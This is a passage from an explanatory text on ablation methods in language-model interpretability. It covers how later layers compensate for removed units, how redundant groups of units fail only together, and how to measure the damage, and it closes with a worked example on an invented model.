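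Antverg and Belinkov also distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses. A separate classifier may be able to detect tense from a channel that no later layer depends on. The channels that were most useful to their classifiers were not the ones that most affected the model's output. To show that a unit matters because of the information it encodes, a tester has to change that information and see the output change to match.

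### When later layers compensate

A unit may also seem unnecessary because later layers make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured the logit, or score before the final softmax, of the model's highest-scoring answer. After a removal, another attention layer often contributed more to this score, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lowered it did so less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

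The study replaced each layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, this removed the layer's contribution as intended, but results varied so much between prompts that resampling only once or twice could give a very misleading answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

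self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect

Self-repair can be measured as Δlogit − Δdirect. Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, and Δdirect is the change that would follow if only the head's own contribution disappeared and everything after it stayed the same. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in experiments on several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

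Possibly 30% of the compensation for a removed head came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining contributions. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, replacing its output with a resampled value shortened the vector 91% of the time. Replacing it with the mean did so 99% of the time, and replacing it with zero always did. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero as a replacement or keeping the original divisor.

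Some of this compensation may be a side effect of how layers normally work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, and cancels more when the previous layer added more. If a test removes the previous layer's contribution, the cancellation presumably shrinks too, so the total effect is smaller than the contribution alone would suggest.

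In Llama 3.1 8B, the beginning-of-sequence token, unlike the other tokens, had no such corrections, so this mechanism probably does little to reduce the effect of losing a massive activation at that token.

One can detect compensation with a third run that removes the unit but holds the outputs of all later blocks at their original values. If the loss is much higher in this run than in the ordinary ablation, later blocks compensated. The method works for units that act directly on the token being predicted, but not for a massive activation at the first token. Such an activation can affect later tokens only through attention, so freezing the later blocks would remove its whole effect.

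A model that compensates for a lost unit has survived the loss, so an operator worried about a damaged unit can accept the result. The small effect may still hide a large contribution by that unit in the intact model, so it is not enough for a researcher who wants to know what the unit normally does.

The harm from removing units also depends on their position in the network. In the bilingual models of Issam and colleagues, removing the selected hidden-state units did more harm when a translation came before each test sentence, with a drop of nearly 5%. In that case the grammar units were mostly in the last layers, and the researchers suggest that too few layers remained to compensate for the loss.

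### Groups that fail only together

Removing one unit at a time can also miss a dependence because several units may do the same job, as with the four critical units of Llama-3.2-1B described earlier. The single-unit result is even more misleading in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing one of its four critical units slightly improved perplexity, from 13.47 to 13.44, while removing all four raised it to about 387,000.

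The failure can be just as abrupt in large models. Qin and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model built on Llama-70B for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after they removed one critical unit, 46% after two and 0.0005% after three.

Testing every possible group of units is not feasible. A set of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so 20 candidate units have 1,048,575. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels in each layer's output, which form about 1.17 × 10¹³ groups of four. Testing those at one per second would take about 370,000 years.

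Qin and colleagues avoided this with a greedy search, which removes units cumulatively in ranked order until the model fails. For 4,096 channels, this takes at most 4,096 tests, or a little over an hour at the same speed.

The tester can then restore each unit in turn while leaving the others out, and drop from the group any unit whose return makes no difference. If few units remain, the tester can try every subset, since four units have only 15 combinations. The search can still miss a smaller group whose members ranked low, which is another reason to repeat it with a different ranking.

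When a group of units is resampled, all the replacement values should come from a single other text, because values from different texts may form a combination that never occurs naturally.

### Measuring the damage

The average loss per token is the best starting point, because it uses every prediction and can reveal small changes. The tester should compare the intact and ablated models text by text, since loss varies far more between texts than most ablations change it. The tester should also measure how far the predictions moved from the intact model's, as Li and Janson did, because a removal that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave the average loss unchanged.

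The test should cover more than one kind of text. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations of Gemma-3-1B, perplexity rose by 4% on Wikipedia articles but by 27% on books. Removing a unit that matters for a rare kind of token can have little effect on the average loss, so the tester should also check which tokens had the largest changes in loss.

Multiple-choice tests can miss a collapse, as the science test did for OLMo-7B, because the right answer can remain more likely than a few fixed alternatives even when all of them have become very unlikely. The tester should also compare the score with the one expected from guessing.

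Loss can also miss a failure, as it did when DeepSeek-R1's super experts were removed. The tester should therefore have the model write several hundred tokens with and without the unit, using the same prompts and settings, and count how many outputs repeat themselves or reach the length limit in each case.

### A worked example with two units

Suppose an invented model has a loss of 2.000 nats per token, and a tester wants to examine two of its units.

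Unit A is a massive activation in one channel at the first token. Across texts that begin with different words, it has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 100. Unit B is a neuron in a middle layer. Its activation is 25 inside quotations, which make up 4% of the tokens, and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 4.9. Suppose that an error in unit B's value causes harm at each token equal to 0.002 nats times the square of the error.

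| Condition | Loss for unit A | Loss for unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Zero | 7.900 | 2.050 |
| Mean over all tokens | 7.880 | 2.048 |
| Mean at the same position | 2.001 | 2.048 |
| Value from another text | 2.002 | 2.096 |
| Best constant | 2.001 | 2.048 |
| Random units, worst of 99 | 2.001 | 2.002 |
| Change of matching size, worst of 99 | 2.400 | 2.006 |

For unit A, the random controls set other channels at the first token to zero, and the matched controls add 2,000 to them. For unit B, both kinds of control fix other neurons in the same layer at their means, and the matched controls use neurons with a standard deviation similar to unit B's.

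Zeroing unit A raises the loss by 5.9 nats, nearly 15 times as much as the worst matched control. The model clearly depends on the unit, and sensitivity to large disturbances explains little of the damage. Replacing the unit's value with its mean at the first token, or with its value from another text, does almost no damage. The average over all tokens is a poor replacement because it is only about 2. The model therefore depends on unit A as a constant, and the unit's small variation makes almost no difference on these texts.

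Zeroing unit B does less harm, raising perplexity only from 7.4 to 7.8, so the model survives without it. Fixing the unit at its mean does almost as much harm as zeroing it, and eight times as much as the worst matched control, so nearly all the harm from zeroing comes from losing the variation in its activation.

Measuring the loss at each token shows where the harm occurs. Setting unit B to zero raises the loss only on tokens inside quotations, by an average of 1.25 nats. Resampling doubles the total harm because it also puts a value of 25 into ordinary text, which makes the model treat that text as a quotation. Half of the harm from resampling therefore comes from deleting the unit's signal inside quotations, and the other half from this spoofing.

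The tester sets unit B to 25 in ordinary text to confirm what it encodes. If the probability of a closing quotation mark rises from 0.1% to 20% and other predictions barely change, unit B carries changing information about quotations that the model uses. A multiple-choice test without quotations would have shown no effect.

The tester still has to check whether another neuron acts as a backup. Suppose fixing a second neuron at its mean raises the loss by 0.004 nats alone, but fixing both it and unit B raises the loss by 0.300. The separate effects add up to only 0.052, so the two neurons can largely replace each other. The test of unit B alone therefore greatly understated how much the model relies on this information.
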